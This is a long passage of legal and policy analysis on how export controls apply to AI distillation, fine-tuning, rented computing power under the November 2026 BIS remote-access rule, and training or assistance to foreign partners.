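The Center for Data Innovation reasonably objects that the definition is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. Any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack can be an entity of concern, so a company in an allied state could face sanctions for breaking a contract term, even if it used its own name and a paid account. A developer could also widen the law's reach by rewriting its terms.

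The executive branch has threatened to use its existing powers against distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual-property theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Chinese officials told their US counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments.

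### Is access a transfer if the user could distil the model?

The main argument for treating access itself as a transfer is that a licence would then be required before a laboratory could collect any answers. A single distillation request can look like ordinary use, and Anthropic recognises a campaign only when it sees many similar requests from coordinated accounts. By then the laboratory has answers that Anthropic cannot take back.

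This argument is too broad, however, because anyone who uses a capable model could save its answers and train another model on them, so nearly every foreign customer would need a licence. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts has not received the model's capabilities merely because it could have tried to distil them. The EAR do not treat potential access to technology as a release, and Harvard Law Review's comparison with object code also counts against the argument.

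The case for treating answers as exports is stronger when they are used for distillation, because part of the model's ability then passes to another model, but the EAR do not clearly cover this. Answers sent out of the United States are technology only if they contain information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Training examples arguably help to develop the student model, but the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Ordinary answers used as training examples are therefore probably unlisted technology at most, and usually need no licence unless the recipient or the use is restricted.

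If a laboratory is added to the Entity List and the training examples it collects count as technology, the provider could need a licence to send them, even though hosted access exports no software. A provider can be civilly liable without knowing who its customer is, so it could break the rules because a listed laboratory used a false identity. The House bill avoids this odd result by punishing the distiller.

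A better rule would treat distillation itself as the transfer, and hold the provider responsible if it knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that a customer was distilling its model. This would leave ordinary customers alone, but the provider would have to investigate suspicious patterns of use.

The House bill excludes distillation that the model's owner has authorised, so a US developer could let a foreign partner train its own model on millions of answers without anyone committing an extraction attack. The partner would gain the same ability as a laboratory that took the answers by fraud. Export controls normally apply to willing suppliers, but without a listed threshold for models, the developer would usually need a licence only if the partner or its intended use was restricted, or if some of the answers were controlled.

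## Fine-tuning and rented computing power: supplying the means to build a capability

A partner can gain a new capability without copying anyone's answers if a developer fine-tunes a model for the partner or rents it the chips to train its own. Neither deal starts with a finished item that an official could classify and license. The capability is created later, partly by the partner, which makes it harder to say what the developer transferred.

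### What each side puts into fine-tuning

Suppose the security company in an allied state wants the developer's model to find flaws in factory control software. Its engineers collect their past reports of flaws, mark which ones were correct, and upload them. The developer's servers then adjust the model's weights until its answers resemble the correct reports.

The developer contributes the chips and the original model, which usually has most of the skill already. The partner contributes the examples and its engineers' judgement of what a good answer looks like, which the developer may not be able to get elsewhere.

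A customer that receives the fine-tuned weights can keep running the model and train it further, while one whose model is hosted by the provider needs an open account to use it. Both keep their training examples, their test questions and what they learned by comparing versions, and can use these to fine-tune another provider's model or one whose weights are public. Closing a fine-tuning customer's account therefore takes back less of what the customer gained than closing the account of someone who only asked the model questions.

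As an intermediate option, the developer could send the partner only the small file of changes that many fine-tuning jobs produce. The file works only with the original weights, so it is useless to a partner that lacks them. But if the original model is public, the file is the only part the partner was missing.

### How much capability fine-tuning adds

What fine-tuning can supply depends heavily on the starting model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models.

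In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. A modest amount of extra training apparently cannot easily supply knowledge that the original model never had.

The maths results in *The Distillation Game* fit this pattern, since further training helped a small model much more on easy problems than on hard ones.

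None of these experiments used a leading closed model, and gpt-oss is much weaker than the models developers keep closed today. OpenAI was also judging its own product. But together the experiments suggest that a partner gets most of a dangerous capability from the original model and comparatively little from the fine-tuning. A government worried about fine-tuning should therefore pay most attention to which model the developer offers.

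Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. A developer that hosts the altered model can test it before the partner uses it and withdraw it if it fails. If the developer delivers the weights instead, its tests cover only the version it sends, and the partner may train the model again.

### Is fine-tuning an export?

Under US rules, hosted fine-tuning looks much like ordinary hosted access. The altered weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answers leave the country, so the reasoning in BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts also applies to the altered weights. But the answers are more likely to contain controlled information, because the partner has trained the model to specialise. The restrictions on US persons' support for weapons programmes also apply.

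The partner's examples travel in the opposite direction. If they include controlled technology, they become subject to the EAR when they reach a US server. Under BIS's 2011 opinion, the developer would probably not be the exporter if one of its foreign administrators saw them.

Delivering the altered weights sends a file abroad, which is an export if weights are technology or software. The developer must then determine whether the file needs a licence for that destination. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of the largest closed models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that BIS would have presumed approval for 18 friendly countries, such as France and Japan, and denial elsewhere, unless an exception applied. An altered version of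 a model above the control's threshold would also have been above it. Since BIS rescinded the control in November 2026, the file has probably been an unlisted item, which usually needs no licence to an allied state.

If the developer starts from a public model, the original weights are outside the EAR because they are published. Giving the changes to one customer does not publish them, so they could be subject to the EAR even though the much larger file of original weights is not. This currently makes little practical difference because the control list has no entry for weights.

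Most other definitions also distinguish between using the altered model and holding it. UK guidance requires no licence for using hosted software from abroad, but sending the file would be a transfer and would need a licence if the UK controlled such files. The EU's wording on making software available could cover a download link, but is harder to apply to a model the partner can only query. China's technology regulations are the most likely exception because they cover technical services. A Chinese developer that adapts a model for a foreign client might be exporting technology even if it keeps the weights.

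A contract could also make the partner the owner of an altered model, and the only one allowed to use it, without the partner ever receiving it. Under the cumulative reading of the cluster munitions convention, applied by analogy, this still would not be a transfer, because title would pass without the model moving.

### Computing power: from a free service to a red flag

A partner that rents chips needs nothing from the developer's model. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, supplying computing power is a service outside the EAR. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The firm concludes that, until November 2026, US controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in places where exporting the chips required a licence.

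This mattered little until the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of the chips, as National Law Review recounts. Some of these chips were probably smuggled on to China. But companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, could apparently get the same computing power legally by renting time on them in neighbouring countries.

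BIS first tried to limit this by looking at what the customer would do with the trained model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises its May 2025 policy statement. BIS considered it a "red flag" for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses if a company supplied advanced chips or related services to a cloud provider that would train models for firms based in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model for such firms if the model could support those uses.

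A red flag obliges a company to make enquiries before it goes ahead, but does not itself require a licence. If a Chinese customer said it wanted a chatbot for shoppers, and nothing contradicted this, the supplier could probably continue. But a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same training run might produce a model that could serve as both a shopping assistant and a tool for analysing intercepted messages, and even the customer may not know everything the model can do until training ends.

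### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule of November 2026 relies much less on the customer's intent. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, is based on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

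According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justified the rule by citing the risk that advanced computing power could speed up weapons development, enable sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances.

A licence is required when all of these conditions hold:

- **The act:** Someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or the associated software and technology.
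- **The destination:** The items are going to a data centre outside the United States.
- **The use:** The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of chip speed.
- **The customer:** The access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
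- **The knowledge:** The person making the export or transfer knows about this use.

The data centre's location matters less than the customer's headquarters. A data centre in Ireland needs a licence if it serves enough Chinese companies, even if a US company runs it. But the rule does not cover chips in the United States. National Law Review points out that nobody has exported those chips, so the rule leaves a Chinese company free to rent any number of them from a data centre in Texas. BIS could have reasons for the difference, since US authorities can inspect a domestic data centre more easily, but the customer would get the same model either way.

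The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Japanese operator lawfully buys 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a year later rents 900 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

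Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not let the operator avoid the controls either. The EAR ordinarily do not apply to some foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US components, but Holland & Knight explains that this exclusion is unavailable if the person moving the product has reason to know of the restricted use.

### What a supplier has to know

Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a chip seller that suspects a data centre serves Chinese companies cannot protect itself by not asking.

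BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre it supplies checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to the rule's preamble, quoted by National Law Review, BIS wants to catch companies that try to avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. In some cases, sellers who ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use would need one, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes.

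These duties put much of the enforcement work on private companies. That is probably unavoidable, because only the operator of a data centre in Malaysia, not BIS, can watch who logs in. The presumption of knowledge gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, since those that refuse will have trouble buying more chips.

### Working out the threshold

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, measured in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Each such step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

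989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s come to 11,984,824 TPP, just under the threshold, and 758 come to 12,000,656, just over it. Chips are normally installed eight to a server, so 95 servers are enough. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner, on National Law Review's estimates:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
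|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low for training leading models. Running continuously at their full 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which BIS's former control on model weights began. The former AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The new threshold therefore covers much computing that could not produce a leading model in a reasonable time.

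It still does not cover most small fine-tuning jobs. A company that adapts a public model with a few thousand examples usually needs only a small fraction of 758 chips. A Chinese company could do this abroad and stay well below the threshold, although the older restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence uses would still apply.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. As worded, renting 800 H100s for a day exceeds it and renting 700 for a year does not, although the second customer gets more than 300 times as much computation. A measure of total operations would track the size of the training run more closely. But an exporter has to know whether it needs a licence before it ships the chips, when it can count them more easily than it can predict their hours of use.

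### Linked data centres

BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Linked data centers operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. A digital link is enough, so the buildings can be in different cities.

BIS also appears to add together the chips that different covered companies use. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 80 H100s in one data centre, the total is 800 chips, which exceeds the threshold even though none could train a large model alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve covered companies from the rest. A covered company that rented 700 chips from each of two unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at both.

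### Models trained for someone else

A Chinese company might also ask a firm in Singapore to rent the chips and do the training. The words "to or for" are meant to cover this. In the preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, BIS says a data centre also needs a licence to serve a customer outside the covered countries if that customer is training "SI models" for a covered company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, and D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under arms embargoes.

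The first two situations are fairly clear. If a Chinese bank commissions the Singapore firm to fine-tune a model on 1,000 rented H100s, the bank benefits from the chips just as if it had rented them itself.

The case is less clear if the Singapore firm trains a model for its own business and sells access to hundreds of customers, including the Chinese bank. The preamble, read literally, covers this, but it is uncertain whether BIS would count all 1,000 chips or only the capacity that serves the bank. If it counts all of them, one small Chinese customer could create a licence requirement for the whole data centre. Counting only the bank's share would be more consistent with a threshold based on access.

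The EAR do not control the firm's weights if it publishes them, even if Chinese companies then download them. But the licence requirement concerns the chips, so the exclusion for published information does not obviously exempt the data centre. To apply that requirement, however, BIS would have to treat posting a file for everyone as "providing" it to a covered company, which seems a strained reading.

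### Exceptions and transition

The EAR's usual licence exceptions do not apply to section 744.24 unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS decides licence applications case by case. The main exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content to users. A Chinese online shop can rent any number of chips to recommend products to its customers, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Greenberg Traurig, a system that also generates new text, images or software does not qualify for the exclusion.

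Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres that were already giving covered companies significant access have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement depends on the destination, not on who rents the chips. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

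BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and it can still change any of these provisions.

### Whether BIS had the power

BIS requires a licence for the chips because of what someone will do with them. The rule does not treat renting out computing power as itself an export. End-use controls have long worked this way, and the chips remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. BIS has used conditions on hardware to limit remote use before. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

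According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be using the new rule to regulate the chips and also a service that non-US companies provide with them, despite its widely cited advice that supplying computing capacity is outside the EAR. Jones Day likewise describes the rule as requiring licences based on services. The firms have a point about the rule's effect, because a data centre now needs BIS's permission to serve a large Chinese customer.

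BIS's position is strongest for new shipments. If BIS can refuse a licence for chips that will help to build weapons, it can probably refuse one for chips that a Chinese laboratory will use remotely. Its position on changes of use after delivery is more debatable, but these fit the existing definition of an in-country transfer, which is a change in end use or end user.

The 90-day requirement for existing services is the hardest part to defend. Suppose an operator installed its chips in 2024 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since. In 2027 it exports nothing, transfers nothing and changes no use. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. The stated consequence, which Morrison Foerster quotes, is that the operator may "face future export restrictions". This sounds more like a threat to cut off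 its future chip supplies than a penalty for a violation.

### The claim about the 2023 rule

BIS also maintains that part of this prohibition dates from October 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) extended the chip controls to exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a covered country. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS claims that the 2023 requirement was never limited to cases where such an entity received the chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that the requirement also covered cases where the entity was a data centre's only remote user or used more than half of its computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

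This older control can apply where the new one does not. If a small data centre with 600 H100s rents 400 of them to a Chinese company, it provides only about 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But the company uses two-thirds of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the seller of the chips needed a licence if it sold them for that purpose. The Japanese operator in the earlier example exceeds the new threshold, because the 900 chips its Chinese customer rents provide about 14.2 million TPP, but those chips are only 45% of its total, short of the majority that the older control requires.

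The words "for an entity" can mean what BIS says they mean. In ordinary speech, someone who buys equipment so that a client can use it has bought it for the client. If the words covered only the recipient named on the delivery note, the 2023 control would also have been very easy to avoid.

Most of the other evidence counts against the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its regulation illustrates the phrase with a cloud provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere, which would receive the chips itself. The example does not exclude other cases, but if BIS had meant to cover Chinese customers of foreign cloud providers, it would have been natural to mention them, especially since it had told companies in 2009 that such services were outside the EAR.

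The May 2025 guidance is also hard to reconcile with the claim. If the main remote user of a data centre was a Chinese company, on BIS's current reading the chips already needed a licence, whatever the company did with them. Yet the guidance described training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of particular prohibited uses. BIS could reply that the guidance also dealt with customers who used less than half of a data centre.

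In further guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) insisted that companies still needed licences for chips destined for covered entities abroad, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* notes, however, that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of section 744.23(a), where BIS first put it. In the same guidance, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities if they were otherwise complying with the EAR. An operator with a large Chinese customer could reasonably have found this reassuring, although the word "otherwise" leaves BIS some discretion.

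Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban. A court might accept BIS's reading for future sales but hesitate to punish a company for failing to anticipate it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. WilmerHale reads BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a change in the law, but agencies also ask for legislation to settle doubts about powers they believe they already have.

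The bill had not become law by 18 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it before then, either separately or as part of a larger measure such as the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress usually completes in December.

The Remote Access Security Act would do more than support the new rule on chips. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR. A closed model's weights on a US server are probably such an item. BIS could then argue that it may require a licence for a foreign customer to query or fine-tune the model there, without having to show that anyone had exported or released anything.

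## Instruction and assistance: when teaching a partner is regulated

The controls on rented computing power still depend on hardware. Under grant (d), however, the developer's engineers teach a course and ship nothing. The EAR cover the course if it reveals controlled technology, but most of it may be public knowledge, and some of the most valuable help is work that an engineer does for the partner without explaining it.

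Other rules regulate the help itself, in three ways:

- Help treated as transfer: the law puts training and advice in the same category as designs and documents, so both need permission.
- Help regulated for its purpose: anyone may teach unless the teaching serves a listed use, such as weapons development.
- Help banned separately: a treaty forbids states to transfer a weapon and also forbids them to assist others in getting one.

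### Help treated as transfer

The ITAR, which the State Department administers, require approval for "defense services". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense service* section lists three kinds, which count whether they take place in the United States or abroad:

- assistance, including training, to foreign persons in designing, making, testing, modifying, operating or using a defense article (an item on the US list of military items), among other activities;
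- giving foreign persons controlled technical data;
- military training of foreign units and forces, formal or informal, including correspondence courses, publications and military advice.

The wording on assistance covers teaching based on its subject, while the wording on military training covers it based on who the students are and doesn't mention defense articles.

Before providing a defense service, a US person must send the State Department a proposed agreement that describes the assistance and know-how in detail. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, this requirement applies even if all the information used is in the public domain. Brown University's *Defense Services* therefore warns university staff that published research can become part of a defense service if they use it to train a foreign military unit.

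This is stricter than the EAR's treatment of published technology, but the strictness is justified because an instructor, unlike a published manual, can watch a trainee and correct mistakes. The drawback is that officials may have to review help that adds very little to what the recipient could have read.

The ITAR contain an exemption for training in the basic operation and maintenance of defense articles lawfully exported to the same recipient. A wider exemption for maintenance covers NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden, but it excludes upgrades that improve an article's performance. Every approved agreement must contain a clause against passing on any "defense service exported from the United States" without permission, so the ITAR treat a service as something that can be exported and then passed on by its recipient.

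The definition applies less clearly to foreign intelligence agencies, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help to them "a murky area". In July 2024, the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition after reviewing which activities give foreigners a critical military or intelligence advantage. The draft, quoted in National Law Review (2024), covered "assistance, including training or consulting". The definition in force in June 2026 did not include these changes.

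Part 810 of the US Department of Energy's regulations, which covers foreign nuclear programmes, defines technology as "assistance or technical data" required to develop, produce or use certain nuclear plants and equipment. Assistance includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. A transfer of technology can therefore consist entirely of teaching, and the department counts "the transfer of knowledge and expertise" among the transfers its rules may cover.

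Part 810 covers civilian work, such as advice on a power reactor, even if nobody suspects a weapons programme. The Secretary of Energy has authorised in advance ordinary help to a list of countries. Help with the most sensitive activities, such as enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, needs specific approval for every country. In deciding, officials consider how much the help would add to the country's existing capabilities and whether the country could get comparable help elsewhere. Hoefer describes a similar test for AI models.

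### Help regulated for its purpose

The EAR's main rule on help is section 744.6, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* sets out. BIS revised the controls in 2021 to implement ECRA, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains. A person needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

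- The person: a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, a US company, or anyone who is in the United States.
- The act: "support", which includes performing any contract, service or employment that may assist or benefit a listed use or user.
- The purpose: chemical or biological weapons anywhere; nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries; certain whole plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients; or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries.
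- The knowledge: the person knows that the work may help in this way.

Section 744.6 does not name training, but "any contract, service, or employment" is broad enough to include it. The knowledge condition is fairly easy to meet, because a teacher need only know that the work may help. BIS refuses a licence if the support would make a material contribution to weapons, and presumes refusal if the support is for military intelligence. The section does not apply where another department already licenses the activity, so the State Department still licenses defense services.

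Section 744.6 covers help to military intelligence, but not to a foreign army in general or to a civilian spy agency. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) proposed adding military end users, military production and intelligence end users, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include them.

BIS can also tell a particular US person that an activity needs a licence because it could involve support for a listed use or user. This power would have suited hosted access better than the one Lutnick used in June 2026, because running a model for customers is a service, so BIS would not have had to show that Anthropic exported anything. But it would have had to connect the service to weapons or military intelligence, which would have been hard for every foreign customer.

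The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines technical assistance as technical support of almost any kind, including instruction, advice, training and the transmission of working knowledge. It covers help provided from the EU into another country, help that EU residents give abroad, and help they give to foreign residents temporarily in the EU.

Article 8 requires authorisation only if the help relates to a listed item and the authorities have informed the provider that the item is, or may be, intended for a forbidden use. One of the regulation's catch-all provisions lists the forbidden uses, which include uses connected with weapons of mass destruction. A provider that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend these rules to unlisted items, or to cases in which a provider has grounds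 to suspect a forbidden use.

An EU engineer who describes a controlled design by telephone to someone outside the EU exports it. If she explains the same design in person to a foreign visitor in her laboratory, only the narrower rule on technical assistance applies. The University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* gives the example of a non-EU researcher who receives technical help while working with listed items in an EU laboratory. Foreign visitors are generally free to work with controlled items inside the EU, but Article 8 applies if the laboratory knows of a forbidden use or the authorities have told it of one.

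The EU rule also exempts help to residents of close partners such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but Part 810 requires approval for help with uranium enrichment even for the closest ally.

### The weapons conventions ban assistance outright

Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to transfer biological weapons to any recipient. It separately obliges them "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" states, groups of states or international organisations to make or acquire such weapons. Article I of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also bans both transfer and assistance, but its ban on assistance covers help to "anyone", which includes companies and private groups. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also mentions transfer and assistance separately.

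These treaties ban help separately from transfer, which is some evidence that "transfer" does not include help. If it did, the treaties would hardly need a second clause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because drafters sometimes repeat themselves to close loopholes. Either way, a government cannot make forbidden help lawful by licensing it.

Neither convention defines assistance or specifies how closely it must be connected to a weapon. A lecture on virology might help a future weapons maker, but both conventions protect scientific exchange for peaceful purposes, so general teaching cannot by itself count as prohibited assistance. A tutor who shows a known weapons team how to grow a pathogen is clearly providing it. Bengio and colleagues warn of accidental violations in research between these extremes, where a scientist trying to measure a danger may produce useful instructions.

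The conventions bind states, so an engineer's personal liability depends on national law. In the United States, knowingly assisting a foreign state or organisation to develop a biological weapon is a crime that can carry a life sentence.

### Published material and ordinary teaching

The EAR exclude information that a university releases in its catalogue courses, and the ITAR's definition of technical data excludes general principles that schools and universities commonly teach. These exclusions cover the content of a lesson, but teaching it to a particular student can still be regulated.

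| Rule | What triggers it | Is help exempt if it uses only public information? |
|---|---|---|
| ITAR, assistance | Help with a defense article | No |
| ITAR, military training | Training a foreign unit or force | No |
| Part 810 | Assistance required for listed nuclear activities | Yes |
| EAR, section 744.6, general prohibitions | Knowledge that the work may help a listed use or user | No express exemption |
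| EU, Article 8 | A listed item and a forbidden use, with notice or awareness | Yes |
| Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Assisting with prohibited weapons | No express exemption |

Even where the exemption exists, people can disagree about what is public. Part 810 defines publicly available information as generally accessible without restriction. But NNSA (2018), the part of the Energy Department that handles these cases, said in a presentation that it did not count information available only through search engines or Wikipedia, reasoning that few people would base significant work on unknown sources. That may be true, but a page that anyone can open fits the regulation's definition. NNSA also said that training on industry standards or common knowledge may count as public, and advised companies to check first.

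### The Project Raven settlement

The best settled example of unlicensed help in the cyber field is a 2021 US case involving Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all former US intelligence or military personnel. They worked on Project Raven, a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Lawfare, they began as contractors for a US company and stayed after a UAE company took over. They eventually enabled UAE intelligence services to break into smartphones without the owner clicking on anything.

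Court documents quoted in Dark Reading's *International Insider Threat* describe the men as senior managers at a firm that "supported and carried out" hacking operations. According to SecurityWeek, the Justice Department alleged that they had committed computer fraud and provided defense services without a licence. In a document about one of the men that was later filed in court, the State Department (2023) treated at least one of the hacking systems as a defense article, so helping with it fell under the ITAR.

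The three signed a deferred prosecution agreement on 14 September 2021. They agreed to pay $1.685 million in total, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*. Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* gives the shares as $750,000 for Baier, $600,000 for Adams and $335,000 for Gericke. They also had to cooperate with investigators and cut their ties with UAE intelligence and law enforcement. The agreement ran for three years, according to the Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme*.

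Lawfare says this was the first time the Justice Department had charged hacking as an ITAR violation, and calls the agreement extraordinarily lenient. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided how far the definition of a defense service extends in cyber work. The violation also involved skilled work for a foreign client, including building and running systems, rather than classroom teaching.

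A more recent case does concern teaching, but it began only in February 2026 and the charges are still allegations. Prosecutors accuse Gerald Brown, a former US Air Force pilot, of training Chinese military pilots without a licence. *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military* (Lendon, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought Brown's work as a simulator instructor might have involved only basic flying, in which case China possibly learned no tactics from him. That would be a weak defence under the ITAR's wording, because military training can be regulated even if it contains no secrets. *Ex-Air Force pilot arrested for allegedly training Chinese military pilots without authorization* (Fox News) quotes a senior Justice Department official saying that US persons need a State Department licence to train a foreign military.

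### A public course on AI

None of these rules mentions AI models, so a developer has to apply the general wording. Free online lectures on training and testing models are the easiest case. They are published, so posting them needs no licence under the EAR. The EU exempts public information from its rules on technical assistance. The ITAR mention educational publications only as a means of training foreign units and forces, and a course for the general public is not that kind of training.

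Section 744.6 expressly exempts published material only in its rules on chipmaking. The better reading is that it still covers a public lecture only if the lecturer knows of a specific connection to a listed use or user. Knowing that someone with bad intentions might watch should not be enough, because almost any public teaching about chemistry or computing could then need a licence. The lecturer could need one if she starts answering questions from a team that she knows works for Chinese military intelligence.

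### A course for one partner

Suppose the developer's engineers spend a week with the security company in the allied state, teaching its staff to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company works for private customers. A general-purpose commercial model is probably not a defense article, and the staff are not a military unit, so the training is probably not a defense service.

The EAR could still cover parts of the course as a release of technology. They control technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run outside commands, but exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. Lessons on finding flaws and reporting them to the software's maker should therefore be fairly safe, but teaching how to turn those flaws into attack tools is riskier, even with the same model and examples.

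If the students came from the allied country's military cyber unit, the same course would probably need State Department approval, even if every slide were public. The exemption for basic training might not help, because it applies to lawfully exported defense articles. The odd result is that a foreign army could buy a US missile and learn its basic operation without a separate training agreement, but might need one to learn how to use a commercial AI model.

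"Military training" might not include everything soldiers are taught. Teaching an army's cyber unit to find weaknesses in networks plainly has a military use, but showing its clerks how to summarise letters with a model has little to do with fighting. The Justice Department official's statement in the Brown case would cover both, though it is a prosecutor's summary and not a ruling on software training.

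If the students worked for a civilian intelligence agency in the allied state, the legal position would be even less certain. Section 744.6 would not normally apply to an ally's agency, and whether the ITAR applied would depend mainly on whether the course helped with a defense article. A commercial model used alone may not be a defense article, but an intelligence agency's hacking system built around it could be.

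### Engineers on the partner's site

The developer might instead send engineers to the partner's office to tune a model that runs on the partner's servers. The engineers choose training examples, adjust the model and test it until it reliably finds flaws. The partner keeps the altered model, unlike with hosted fine-tuning.

If the engineers explain nothing and reveal no controlled information, their work is not a release under the EAR. Any weights they bring are a separate, though probably unlisted, export. Section 744.6 can cover the work, but only if the engineers know that it may help a listed use or user.

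Under the ITAR, the tuning is a defense service if the system is a defense article, because the definition of a defense service includes modifying and testing. It also includes development, so the engineers may need approval from the start if they are helping to build a system that will become a defense article. Project Raven suggests that officials could treat a system for breaking into foreign phones as a defense article. A tool that scans consenting customers' networks is much harder to describe as military. Officials have not published a threshold for when a tuned AI model becomes a defense article.

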